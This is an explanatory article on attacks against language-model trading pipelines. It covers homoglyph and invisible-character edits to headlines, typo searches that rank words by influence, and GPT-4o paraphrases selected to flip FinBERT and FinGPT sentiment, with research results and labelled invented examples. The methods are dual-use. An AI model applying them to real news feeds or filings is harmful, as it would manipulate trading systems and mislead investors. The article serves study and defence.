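# Altered news headlines as an attack on AI stock-trading systems

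## How does a news headline become a trade?

Here, a trading system means software that turns prices and news into buy, hold or sell orders with little or no human review. Some of these systems use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process or produce language. The model decides which company a headline concerns and whether the news is good or bad. In an altered-headline attack, someone tries to mislead the system by changing the text so slightly that a human reader notices little or nothing, for instance by swapping a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet. If the model then misjudges the company or the news, the system may miss a trade or make a wrong one. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built such a system, fed it altered headlines and measured the effect on its simulated profits. Their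 design is the main example here.

Firms automate news reading because prices take time to reflect the news. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* summarizes recent research with language models, which finds that the delay lasts up to a few days, long enough for sophisticated investors to earn a small profit after trading costs. Quoniam Asset Management, which invests by systematic rules, runs more than 1.5 million articles a day through large language models to produce signals for equity index futures, bonds and currencies, according to Markets Media Europe's *This Week from Trader TV* (2026). Its upgraded sentiment strategy scores the forward-looking parts of the news, as Lipsky reports in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* (2026). In Financial Investigator's *AI and quant investing* (2025), the firm described a backtest, a simulation on past data, in which a language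 model read central-bank communications and traded government bond futures based on them. The strategy returned 4.4% a year, against 2.7% for an older machine-learning method. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because Quoniam ran the test itself, over the years 2011 to 2025, and the model had probably seen text from much of that period in training.

Other designs assess individual companies. In *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing Enhancing Risk-Adjusted Returns with LLMs*, Barbon, Anic and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether recent news about a stock suggested that its past returns would continue. They used the resulting scores to choose which S&P 500 stocks to hold and how much of each. This strategy beat the same strategy without the news scores.

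Johnsen and Shasharina report contrary evidence in *The Mechanism Survives, the Magnitude Doesn’t*, an audit of a live pipeline that reads headlines about roughly 850 listed companies every night. Across 24,143 company-days in May and June 2026, the correlation between a day's sentiment and the next day's return was 0.006, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any price move that accompanied the news came on the same day. The headlines came from free Google News feeds, which over-represent sites that repackage other outlets' reporting, so the result may not apply to a firm that pays for a faster feed.

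Trading systems also differ in how much a human checks. *AI in quantitative investing* (2026), an advertisement sponsored by the data vendor LSEG, presents human oversight as central to quantitative investing. At the other extreme, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) covers a newer design in which a language-model agent reads the feed and makes the trading decision itself. The system of Rizvani and colleagues falls between these. No person intervenes, but the language model only supplies a number, and a fixed formula makes the decision.

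### From the feed to a company

Rizvani and colleagues discuss a headline from mid-2024, "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion". A trading system can buy such a headline from a vendor such as Refinitiv, as Rizvani and colleagues' system does, or collect it from public feeds and web pages. Johnsen and Shasharina collect theirs, searching for each company's ticker (the short code under which an exchange lists a share), its full name and a few vetted synonyms, so that a headline about "Facebook" also counts as news about Meta. They don't use the body of the article, which usually includes paragraphs about interest rates or the wider sector that can distort the reading of what happened to the company.

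The next step is company matching, in which the system decides which listed company the headline is about. A search alone is not enough. When Rizvani and colleagues queried the vendor for Microsoft, the results included the Nvidia headline because the article's text mentioned that Microsoft's shares had fallen by 1%. Without a matching step, the system would have treated the good news about Nvidia as news about Microsoft.

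To match headlines to stocks, the researchers give a language model a numbered list of headlines and the tickers of the stocks the system trades. The model returns one ticker per headline, or "unrecognized" if it finds no confident match. The researchers checked about 7,000 matches by hand and report that all were correct. In their comparison of ten models, however, matching accuracy on unaltered headlines ranged from 89% to 97%. Headlines that a model left unrecognized may account for the difference, but the paper does not explain it.

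### From a company to a sentiment score

The system now needs a sentiment score, from -1 for bad news to +1 for good news. In the main version, FinBERT, a small language model that specialises in the tone of financial text, produces this score. It builds on BERT, a general model that Google released in 2018, which converts a sentence into numbers that a classifier can sort and does not write replies. Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, adapted BERT to finance because general-purpose models of the time handled the field's specialised language poorly and there were too few labelled examples to train a new model from scratch.

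In *FinBERT*, Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) trained a separate model with the same name as Araci's on a large body of financial communications. Rizvani and colleagues cite a later paper from this second group, but they list the public release of Araci's model in their settings, so their results most likely describe Araci's model. They also report a company-matching accuracy for FinBERT, although a tone classifier cannot answer a written request for a ticker, and it is unclear from the paper which component did the matching in that version.

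General-purpose models such as GPT-5 or Claude take instructions in ordinary language, so one model can do both steps. Rizvani and colleagues replaced FinBERT in the system with several of these models. They prompted the models to score each headline +1, 0 or -1 and to give a confidence between 0 and 1.

A different instruction can produce a different kind of score. Johnsen and Shasharina ask Claude whether a headline contains new, specific and verifiable information that is likely to move the company's stock. FinBERT scores only the tone of the words, but it processes about 400 articles a second on their own hardware. The two models gave the same label to 67.8% of 30,905 articles. Most of the disagreements were headlines that Claude labeled neutral and FinBERT labeled positive or negative, such as a report that a share price had already risen. The Nvidia headline above also describes a past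 rise, so a tone model would give it a high score, while Claude under that prompt would probably label it neutral.

### From scores to an order

A company may have several headlines in a day, or none. Rizvani and colleagues first take the mean of the day's scores:

daily score = sum of the scores of the day's headlines ÷ number of headlines

Single days are noisy, so the system then averages over a week:

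average sentiment = sum of the daily scores for today and the six days before ÷ 7

Meanwhile a second model forecasts the price. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network for data that come in sequence, and it reads the past 50 days of opening, high, low and closing prices and trading volumes. The system expresses its forecast as a proportion of today's price:

forecast price change = (forecast price for tomorrow − today's price) ÷ today's price

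It combines the two:

combined signal = (price weight × forecast price change) + (news weight × average sentiment)

Neither weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1. If the combined signal is above a set threshold, the system buys. If the signal is below the negative of that threshold, the system sells short, selling borrowed shares with the aim of buying them back at a lower price. Otherwise, it holds cash. The system makes at most one decision a day for each stock, using information available at the end of the day, and the order executes when the market opens the next day. This delay keeps the simulation from trading on information that was not yet available.

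The paper explains that the weights and the threshold came from tuning on earlier data, but it does not print their values. The following numbers are therefore **invented**, to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the price model forecasts a rise of 1%, or 0.01, that average sentiment is 0.20, and that the price weight is 0.8 and the news weight 0.2. The combined signal is

(0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048

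With a threshold of 0.04, the system buys. In this example, the news contributes five times as much as the price forecast, though its weight is a quarter as large. This is because sentiment ranges from -1 to +1, while a one-day forecast is usually a few hundredths at most.

Now suppose one of the seven days got its daily score of 0.40 from a single headline, and the system fails to match that headline to the company. If the system counts that day as zero, the sum of the seven daily scores falls from 1.40 to 1.00, the average falls to 0.143, and the signal falls to 0.037, so the system no longer buys. The table adds two variations on this invented case.

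| What happens to the day that should score 0.40 | Average sentiment | Combined signal | Order at a threshold of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads it correctly | 0.200 | 0.048 | Buy |
| The system loses it and counts the day as zero | 0.143 | 0.037 | None |
| The system loses it and averages the other six days | 0.167 | 0.041 | Buy |
| The system misreads it as -0.40 | 0.086 | 0.025 | None |

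The second and third rows differ only in how the system treats a day without headlines, and this difference determines whether it buys. Rizvani and colleagues give no rule for such days, when their formula for the daily score would divide by zero, so anyone reconstructing their system has to guess how it handles them.

### Losing a headline and misreading its tone

A trading system can mishandle a headline at either of the two steps that use a language model. In company matching, it can assign the headline to the wrong company or to none. In sentiment scoring, it can misread the tone of a headline that it matched correctly.

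A misread headline can change the daily score more than a missing one. If a day's only headline goes missing and the day counts as zero, the score moves towards neutral by at most 1. Losing good news therefore lowers the signal, while losing bad news raises it and may lead the system to buy a share it would have avoided. If only one of several headlines goes missing, the change depends on how much that headline differed from the rest. Misreading the tone can move the score from +1 to -1, a change of 2. The weekly average divides either change by seven, but the error stays in the average for seven days and can influence each day's decision. In the invented example, a reading of -1 for one day would lower average sentiment to zero and the signal to 0.008. That would stop the purchase but come nowhere near triggering a short sale.

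Rizvani and colleagues produced both errors with the same nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024. When they put lookalike letters into the company's name, the system matched none of them, though it had matched eight of the unaltered headlines. Eight of the nine sentiment scores moved by 0.08 or less, so an operator who watched only the scores would have seen nothing odd. When the researchers instead added hidden text, words in a page's code that a browser does not show, seven of the nine scores went from positive to negative, one of them from 0.90 to -0.92.

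Both errors also occur without an attacker. In *Nine Pounds of Ore for an Ounce of Gold*, Johnsen describes how Google News took a report about the investor Bill Ackman buying into a large technology company and filed it under BILL Holdings, a small financial-technology firm. Before Johnsen and Shasharina added a filter for such cases, five companies with easily confused tickers or names accounted for 6.2% of all the articles they collected. FinBERT can also misread tone. It rated a headline about Cisco laying off 4,000 employees as neutral, apparently because the wording is so dry. It also rated as neutral 44 of 106 headlines from one night that Claude judged to be good or bad news. This is only a rough guide to how often FinBERT is wrong, because Claude may also have misjudged what a headline meant for the stock. A model's confidence gives little warning of errors. *Target-aware Financial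 Sentiment*, by Shasharina and Johnsen, found that the worst errors in attributing sentiment to a company came when the classifier was most confident.

### Errors that someone causes on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, and the small change is called a perturbation. The idea was applied to trading before language models were. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes perturbing a live stream of market data rather than news. Its algorithm used known market data to compute one small perturbation that could mislead several price-prediction models, including on data the algorithm had not seen.

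The tests in that work covered two types of attack common in this field. In a white-box attack, the attacker can access the model's internals, such as its parameters, and calculate which change will move the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and must use general knowledge of how such models fail, try inputs and watch the results, or practise against a substitute model.

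Rizvani and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who knows that the system reads headlines, matches them to companies and scores them, and knows at least one stock that it trades. The attacker has no access to the models' parameters, the price data or the full list of stocks, and can alter headlines on only one day. The researchers argue that these assumptions are more realistic than those in most earlier work on finance, which gave attackers white-box access, control over training data or influence over long stretches of market history.

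Such an attacker cannot see the combined signal or the threshold it must clear, and so cannot tell whether the attack will stop a purchase. In the invented example, losing the day that scored 0.40 lowers the combined signal by about 0.011. That cancels the purchase if the signal starts at 0.048, but not if it starts at 0.060.

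## Why does a lookalike letter change what a model reads?

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called its code point, and a font supplies the glyph, the shape that appears on the screen. The Latin letter "a" has the code point U+0061. Cyrillic, the alphabet of Russian and several other languages, has a letter that looks the same in most fonts, but its code point is U+0430. Lookalike characters with different code points are called homoglyphs. Unicode keeps them separate because they are used differently in their own alphabets. For example, the Cyrillic capital that looks like a Latin "B" has a different lowercase form.

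An encoding then turns each code point into bytes. The most common is UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in July 2024 (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*). It uses one to four bytes per character. The Latin "a" takes one byte and its Cyrillic lookalike takes two, so "Tesla" takes five bytes in Latin letters and six if its last letter is Cyrillic.

Software that counts words can also miscount such text. Di Cristofaro ran a short sentence containing emojis and lookalike letters through three programs that linguists use. A person would count eight words, but one program counted nine and the other two counted thirteen.

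### One Cyrillic letter in "Tesla"

In the invented headline "Tesla shares surge after record deliveries", an attacker could replace the "a" in "Tesla" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

The simplest way to find the company is exact string matching, which compares the code points of a known name with those in the headline, one by one. The first four agree, but the fifth is U+0061 (Latin) in the known name and U+0430 (Cyrillic) in the headline, so the match fails. Ignoring capitals doesn't help, since the lowercase form of a Cyrillic letter is still Cyrillic. Unicode's standard normalisation forms don't help either, because they keep the two alphabets separate.

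Before a language model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT and the models built on it, including FinBERT, use a word-piece tokenizer, whose vocabulary contains common words and word fragments. For each word, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that continues from there, until it reaches the end. If the vocabulary contains "Tesla", the name becomes a single token. When a Cyrillic letter replaces the final "a", the name no longer matches a whole entry, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps "Tes", "l" and the Cyrillic letter. If the vocabulary has no entry for that letter, the tokenizer replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token.

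An unknown token shows that a word was there but not which word. Pajola and Conti (2021) give the example "Liam meets Noel" in *Fall of Giants*. If neither name is in the vocabulary, the model receives "unknown meets unknown". Similarly, a headline whose company name becomes an unknown token could be about any company.

The GPT models and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, use a byte-level tokenizer instead. Its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so it can represent any text without an unknown token. The tokenizer joins neighbouring bytes into longer tokens, using a list of pairs that were frequent in the text it was built from. The ordinary name can become a single token this way. In the altered name, a Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin "a" needed to complete that token, so the name stays split into several tokens. The Cyrillic letter's two bytes may still join into one token,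 because the letter is common in Russian.

The table compares the three methods. The fragments are **illustrative**, since every model has its own vocabulary.

| Method | Ordinary "Tesla" | "Tesla" with a Cyrillic last letter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string matching | Match | No match |
| Word-piece tokenizer | One token, if the vocabulary contains the name | "Tes" + "l" + Cyrillic letter, or one unknown token |
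| Byte-level tokenizer | One token, if the list of pairs builds the name | "Tes" + "l" + Cyrillic letter |

The model next converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector for "Tesla" reflects the many sentences about cars, batteries and share prices that contained the name. The fragments of the altered name have vectors learned from other contexts. "Tes" begins many unrelated words, and the Cyrillic letter occurs mostly in Russian text. The model never receives the shapes of the letters, so its input doesn't show that the Cyrillic letter looks like the one it replaced.

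Large models can sometimes recover the name anyway, because their training text included mixed alphabets and discussions of lookalike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) searched for lookalikes that would mislead popular chatbots and found that they often recognised the substitute and restored the original. The chatbots failed on some characters, including one lookalike for the digit 7 that people read easily. Other words in the headline may help too, since a model could probably guess the company from a mention of Elon Musk. The ten models that Rizvani and colleagues tested varied widely in their ability to match altered names.

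### Why the tone survives

Company matching depends on the name, but sentiment depends mostly on other words, such as "surge" and "record" in the invented headline. The letters in those words have not changed, so they produce the same tokens as before, and a tone classifier like FinBERT can still rate the headline as positive without identifying the company.

The nine Nvidia headlines fit this explanation. They are a demanding test because Rizvani and colleagues replaced the letters throughout the name, not just one. The largest change in score was from -0.290 to -0.068, which is still slightly negative. Another headline also started at -0.290 but moved only to -0.210. The name therefore has some influence on FinBERT's score. One headline's score did not change. The system had failed to match that headline even before the attack, so the headline probably didn't contain the company's name.

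The separation is weaker in systems that prompt the model to assess what the news means for a particular company, as Johnsen and Shasharina do. The model has to find the company in the headline before it can answer, so an altered name could also affect the score. An attacker could also alter the words that carry the tone instead of the name.

### Four families of invisible change

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four kinds of text change. One uses homoglyphs, and the other three use characters with no visible shape of their own.

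Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. The title of *Bad Characters*, for example, contains 1,000 of them. These characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling whether neighbouring letters join up or combining several emojis into one. But an invisible character inside a company's name can split the name into fragments or add an unknown token.

Reordering controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and a page may mix them with English. They tell software which direction to display a stretch of text, so the order on the screen can differ from the stored order, which is what a model reads. In one of the researchers' examples, a person sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation names account 4321. For a string of n characters, their method produces 2^(n−1) different stored orders that all look the same on the screen,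 or 16 for a five-letter name like "Tesla".

Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, remove a neighbouring character from the display. The model still reads both the removed character and the control.

Boucher and colleagues tested all four families on eight models from Facebook, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, without looking inside the models. Their program altered each text in 32 random ways, submitted the altered versions to the model, and combined and varied the most effective alterations for up to ten rounds. Each version could contain at most five changes. A single change considerably worsened the output of vulnerable models, and three made most of them practically useless. In an example with Google Translate, one Cyrillic letter in "paypal" turned the company's name into the Russian word for "father".

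Two of their experiments resemble the two steps of a trading system. One attacked a BERT model that finds names in text and labels them as people, places or organisations. With five changes, up to 90.2% of attempts produced the attackers' chosen label, though this count is generous because one wrongly labelled token anywhere in the text counted as a success. The other attacked a smaller relative of BERT that sorts text into six emotions, and up to 79.2% of attempts succeeded. In both experiments, success depended on the kind of change, and invisible characters had no effect. The researchers suggest that the tokenizers ignored those characters or that the training data already contained them. FinBERT is built on BERT, so it may well be immune to them too.

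These attackers could submit as many texts as they liked and see each answer. The outsider whom Rizvani and colleagues imagine altering headlines cannot do this with a private trading system, though practising on another model may partly make up for it. Altered texts that Boucher and colleagues developed against Google's translator also misled Microsoft's, and vice versa.

They also wrote that a dishonest company could hide negative information in its filings from the specialist search engines that stock analysts use. An altered word enters a search index under the wrong spelling, so a search for the normal word is less likely to find the document. They didn't test this on filings. Rizvani and colleagues quote the remark in the introduction to their study. Later, in *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control the results of specific searches on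 Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

Other researchers then applied the method to new targets. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes an attack on a system that checks claims against written evidence. A program again searched for the most damaging changes, and it often altered names and main verbs. An automated search can thus find that names are a weak point without any knowledge of finance. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) extended the four families to computer code that GPT models read.

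In experiments on detectors of machine-written text, altering more letters let more texts escape detection, up to a point. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), a RoBERTa detector caught only 0.26% of machine-written texts after every "e" and "a" was replaced with a Cyrillic lookalike. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 5% of characters, or about 15 per text, let 13% of texts escape a RoBERTa detector. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing more made no difference. The choice of letters may explain part of the gap between the two studies, as the earlier one found that replacing vowels was much more effective than replacing consonants.

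The 2026 paper attributes the effect to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer can represent any character. Company matching may depend on a single word, so a few altered letters can be enough to disrupt it. An attacker has to alter much more of the text to mislead a detector, which draws on all of it.

### Invisible characters in commercial services

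Pajola and Conti studied only invisible characters. They inserted these characters into the negative words of 1,094 hateful tweets. One version had a single character in each word, and another had one between every two letters. They submitted the tweets to twelve text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The changes affected eleven of the services, eight of them strongly.

Four of the twelve measured sentiment. The table gives the median negativity of the tweets, on a scale where 1 is the most negative.

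| Service | Unaltered tweets | One invisible character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Unlike the altered company name, this attack changed the words that conveyed the tone, and the tone largely disappeared. In a trading system, it would make bad news look neutral. The researchers could weaken a negative score but could not choose what replaced it. The figures describe the services in 2021, and the researchers informed all four companies, so current versions may behave differently.

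To find out why services differed, Pajola and Conti trained six sentiment classifiers on 1.6 million tweets. The attack most affected those that processed whole words. One such neural network misclassified 6.9% of negative tweets as positive before the attack and 37.8% after a single invisible character was inserted into each negative word. A similar network that processed individual characters and discarded unfamiliar ones was unaffected, because dropping the invisible characters restored the original text. Discarding characters would not protect it from homoglyphs, because removing a Cyrillic "a" from "Tesla" would leave "Tesl".

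### How well homoglyphs did in a contest

In one task of the 2024 CheckThat! contest, teams altered texts to make misinformation classifiers change their output. Two teams relied mainly on homoglyphs, or lookalike letters. Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues (2024), in *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024*, went through each text word by word, replacing a random letter in each word. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, first measured how much each word affected the classifier's output, then attacked the most important words, replacing every letter in them if necessary.

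The table shows the share of texts for which each team changed the classifier's verdict. The two columns are for different classifiers, so they can't be used to rank the teams.

| Type of text | Average length in words | Valle-Aguilera and colleagues, against RoBERTa | Roadhouse and colleagues, against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for fact-checking | 38 | 92% | 73% |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 27 | 18% | 91% |
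| Biased news articles | 605 | 43% | 90% |
| Propaganda | 21 | 31% | 47% |
| Rumours | 253 | 10% | 37% |

The COVID-19 texts show the largest difference, probably in large part because of how much the texts were altered. The altered texts of Valle-Aguilera and colleagues scored 0.996 for character similarity, where 1 means identical to the original, while those of Roadhouse and colleagues scored 0.93. Their 92% for fact-checking also overstates what homoglyphs can do, because their program deleted any single-character token, such as a quotation mark, and they found that removed punctuation accounted for many of the successes in short texts.

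Short texts were not always easy targets. The propaganda texts were the shortest, but both teams changed fewer than half of the verdicts on them. The contestants had to discover which words the classifier depended on. Someone who wants to defeat company matching has a simpler task, because the company's name is the obvious word to alter.

Human judges also rated a sample of the altered texts for how much of the original meaning they kept. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues came first, with 99%, and Roadhouse and colleagues came second. Roadhouse and colleagues placed only fifth of six in the contest's automatic ranking, which combined success with computed measures of similarity. This may be partly because a language model measured meaning, and lookalike letters probably caused errors in it as they did in the classifiers. It gave Roadhouse and colleagues' COVID-19 texts 0.57 out of 1 for meaning.

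### What "imperceptible" covers

The judges in the contest assessed meaning and did not report whether they had noticed anything odd about the letters. A reader can understand a word and still see that one letter is slightly too wide. Boucher and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a change is imperceptible if correctly working software displays the text exactly as before, or if the difference is too small for an average reader to notice in common fonts.

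The second half of that definition means that whether two characters are homoglyphs depends on the font. Two letters that match in one typeface may differ in another, and if a font has no glyph for a character, the screen may show an empty box. Some characters listed as lookalikes are poor matches. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* includes a supposed double of the digit 7 that looks quite different from it. Invisible characters depend less on the font. Reordering and deletion do not depend on it, though some programs handle the reordering controls differently.

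Someone who listens to the headline may notice a lookalike letter that a reader misses. A screen reader, which turns text into speech for blind and partially sighted people, works from the stored characters, so it may mispronounce a name that mixes alphabets or spell it out letter by letter, depending on the product and its language settings.

Copying and pasting normally preserves homoglyphs and invisible characters, so a suspicious reader can paste the text into a program that checks code points. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) offer one on the website for *Bad Characters*. Most systems leave deleted text out of the copy, so deletion controls are harder to catch this way, and an attacker who uses them generally has to deliver the raw characters directly to the model.

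A reader can also discover a substitution by searching a page for "Tesla" and seeing the program skip a headline that plainly contains the name. Boucher and colleagues got about 990 million results when they searched Google for "The meaning of life", but none when they added 250 invisible characters to the phrase. In a large archive, a missing result is much harder to notice because the person searching has to know already that the headline exists.

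Fraudsters have long used lookalike letters in web addresses. In the earliest case that Boucher and colleagues found, from July 2000, fraudsters tricked people into giving away their passwords with an address that replaced the final "l" of "paypal" with a capital "I". Most browsers now convert an address that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters into a visible code, but they display a headline with the same mixture as ordinary text.

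## What do misspellings and rewording do to financial sentiment models?

Unlike a lookalike letter, a misspelling is visible, but people are used to typing errors and usually understand the word anyway. A reworded sentence contains no error at all. Both use ordinary characters, so a program that searches for mixed alphabets will not find them. Most of the attacks in this section leave the company name unchanged and try to change the sentiment score or the price forecast instead.

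### Misspelling the words that matter

An attacker can misspell a word by swapping two neighbouring letters or by dropping, inserting or replacing one. A misspelling disrupts the tokenizer much as a homoglyph does. *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data* (Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu, 2022) shows that BERT's tokenizer keeps "stock" as one token but splits "st0ck", with a zero for the "o", into four.

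A random typo often lands on a word that hardly affects the score, so an attacker first looks for the influential words. A common search needs only the model's output:

1. Score the original text.
2. Remove one word, score the rest and put the word back. Repeat this for every word.
3. Rank the words by how much the score changed.
4. Alter the most influential word and score the text again.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise alter the next word, up to a set limit.

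Suppose a model gives the earlier headline, "Tesla shares surge after record deliveries", a score of 0.90, and that the score is 0.35 without "surge", 0.70 without "record" and 0.88 without "Tesla" (all invented numbers). A word's influence is how much the score changes when it is removed, here 0.55, 0.20 and 0.02, so the search starts with "surge". Ranking all six words takes seven queries. Since FinBERT is public, an outsider can run these queries on a copy and hope that the trading system uses the same model or a similar one.

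According to *Adv-BERT* (2020), Belinkov and Bisk were the first to study keyboard typos as an attack, in 2017. *Adv-BERT* tested typos on BERT and found that replacing one character in an informative word could be enough to change the sentiment label. Typos in informative words harmed BERT most, while people recognised typos more easily in frequent words that carry little information. An attacker who searches for influential words will therefore find those where typos harm the model most and are harder for readers to recognise.

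There seems to be no published test of deliberate misspellings against FinBERT. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the closest experiment on financial text, but they corrupted random words in the sentences used to train BERT and RoBERTa, then tested both models on clean sentences. Their data came from the Financial PhraseBank, which contains 4,840 sentences from financial news that 16 people with a background in finance or business labelled as positive, negative or neutral.

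The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which gives more weight to rare labels than plain accuracy does. Keyboard typos in half the words of each training sentence lowered BERT's score from 85.5 to 82.0, averaged over five runs. Confusions typical of scanned text, such as a zero for an "o", lowered it to 77.5, while deleting half the words lowered it only to 82.5. BERT can learn from badly typed text, but the experiment does not show how a model trained on clean text would score a misspelt headline. The researchers chose the words at random, and they note that errors in important words may do more harm.

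### Rewriting a sentence to defeat a word list

The simplest sentiment programs use a dictionary, a list of positive words and a list of negative ones. A basic version calculates

sentiment = (number of positive words − number of negative words) ÷ number of all words

Many people in finance still prefer this word-list method to a neural network because they can see which words produced the score, but an attacker can see them too. If "lost" is on the negative list, "The company lost its largest customer" gets a negative score. "The company's largest customer now buys elsewhere" conveys the same news but may contain no listed word.

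*Sentiment Spin* (Leippold, 2023) automated such rewriting with GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model from OpenAI. According to the working-paper version, the attack succeeded on close to 99% of the negative sentences in the Financial PhraseBank. Models that take context into account, such as BERT, remained robust. The study's starting point was that companies already adapt the language of their disclosures to machine readers. A company can reword its own bad news without breaking into a news feed.

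That test shows only that BERT is robust to rewrites designed to fool dictionaries. A sentence that avoids the listed words still contains plenty of other evidence of its tone that a context-aware model like BERT can use. Later work designed rewrites to fool context-aware models.

### Paraphrases chosen to mislead FinBERT

Can Türetken (2024) developed the first version of this attack in a master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. Leippold and Turetken (2024) then presented it in *Battle of Transformers*. They used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to paraphrase sentences for FinBERT and FinGPT, a language model adapted to several financial tasks.

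*How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a review of the version that appeared in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* in 2026, describes the procedure. For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that should keep the meaning and the facts. The program then calculates a ratio for each one:

selection ratio = similarity to the original according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity to the original according to the target model

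As an invented example, suppose GPT-4o gives two paraphrases the same similarity score of 0.95, while FinBERT gives one 0.90 and the other 0.60. Dividing GPT-4o's score by FinBERT's gives ratios of 1.06 and 1.58. The program ranks the second paraphrase higher because GPT-4o scores it as close in meaning to the original, while FinBERT scores it as much less similar. GPT-4o then checks that the tone is unchanged, and the program tests the three best candidates on the target.

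Leippold and Turetken call this a white-box attack, while the review calls it black-box. The attacker doesn't need gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would change the output. But the attacker does need the target model's vector representations of the sentences to calculate the ratio. Anyone can get these from FinBERT by downloading it, but not from a private model.

The table gives the share of predictions that changed, using the figures in the review.

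| Dataset | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | Low forties |
| SEntFiN, a set of financial news headlines | 50% | Low forties |

On the PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. A second commentary, *tripping up sentiment indicators*, reports similar figures for FinGPT, with about 40% of assessments changed and accuracy down by about 20%. FinBERT was trained on the PhraseBank, so its 97.2% partly reflects prior exposure to those sentences. It handled paraphrases of them better than paraphrases of text from the other two collections.

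GPT-4o had two roles in the experiment, since it wrote the paraphrases and also judged whether they kept the tone. If it let through a paraphrase that really was less positive than the original, a change of label from positive to neutral would be correct. The errors that the review describes are clearer than that, however. They follow three patterns:

- **Missing direction words.** If a sentence gives an earlier and a later profit but replaces "rose to" with "reached", the models may miss the increase. They seem to depend on the verb more than on the comparison between the numbers.
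- **Shrinking losses.** FinBERT handles a company that "narrowed" its loss correctly, but it may label the sentence as negative if the loss "fell".
- **Misleading single words.** A forecast that sales will "fall between" two figures is neutral, yet FinBERT labels it as negative.

The review's opening example doesn't fit the first pattern. Its paraphrase says operating profit "increased" and was "up" from the earlier figure, but a model can still label it neutral. The main visible omission is "10 percent", which a reader can work out from the two amounts. The three patterns therefore explain only some of the errors.

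A journalist might use any of these phrasings without meaning to mislead. *Tripping up sentiment indicators* treats this sensitivity to ordinary wording as a more practical concern than deliberate attacks, because an attacker would first have to gain access to a fund's data feed.

The two models also made different kinds of error. When FinGPT's predictions changed, they mostly became neutral. On the two datasets other than the PhraseBank, 35% and 36% of its positive predictions became neutral, and fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT's predictions changed from positive to negative more often. Such a reversal can move the daily score twice as far as a change to neutral, so FinGPT's errors would be safer for a trader than flip rates alone suggest.

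### How far a paraphrase can move the score

The selection ratio works because two models can give different values for how much a paraphrase differs from the original. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical measure of vulnerability.

They imagine a small rewording as a list of numbers, u. One matrix, B, converts u into the squared distance that the sentence moves in a reference model, which stands in for a reader's sense of meaning. Another, A, does the same for the target model. The vulnerability of a sentence is then

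λ* = the largest possible value of (uᵀAu ÷ uᵀBu)

For example, if λ* is 9, a rewording that moves the sentence by 0.1 in the reference model can move it by up to √9 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the target. The attacker looks for a direction that moves the sentence only a little in the reference model but a lot in the target.

A large movement doesn't necessarily change the label, because it may run parallel to the boundary between two labels. The researchers therefore calculate a second value, Σ, that counts only movement towards or away from the boundary. If γ is the sentence's distance from the boundary, the theory predicts that the label can change when

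γ ÷ √Σ < η

where η is the largest movement in the reference model that still counts as the same meaning. With an invented γ of 0.6 and a Σ of 9, the left side is 0.2, so an attacker needs a rewording that moves the reference model by more than 0.2.

The researchers tested the theory on FinBERT with sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. For a typical sentence, λ* was about 30 to 110 times as large as Σ, depending on how they modelled the rewording. Most of the changes a paraphrase can make to FinBERT's internal representation therefore have no effect on the label.

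They also generated actual paraphrases for 185 sentences and counted how many sentences had at least one that changed the label while staying close enough to the original. The share was about 11% with four candidates per sentence, 31% with 25, and 39% with all of them. The formula had predicted 97%, which was too high because the candidates varied little in the direction that mattered and because the formula exaggerates the effect of larger changes. The formula was better at ranking sentences by vulnerability. Given one sentence with a successful paraphrase and one without, it picked the vulnerable one about 91% of the time.

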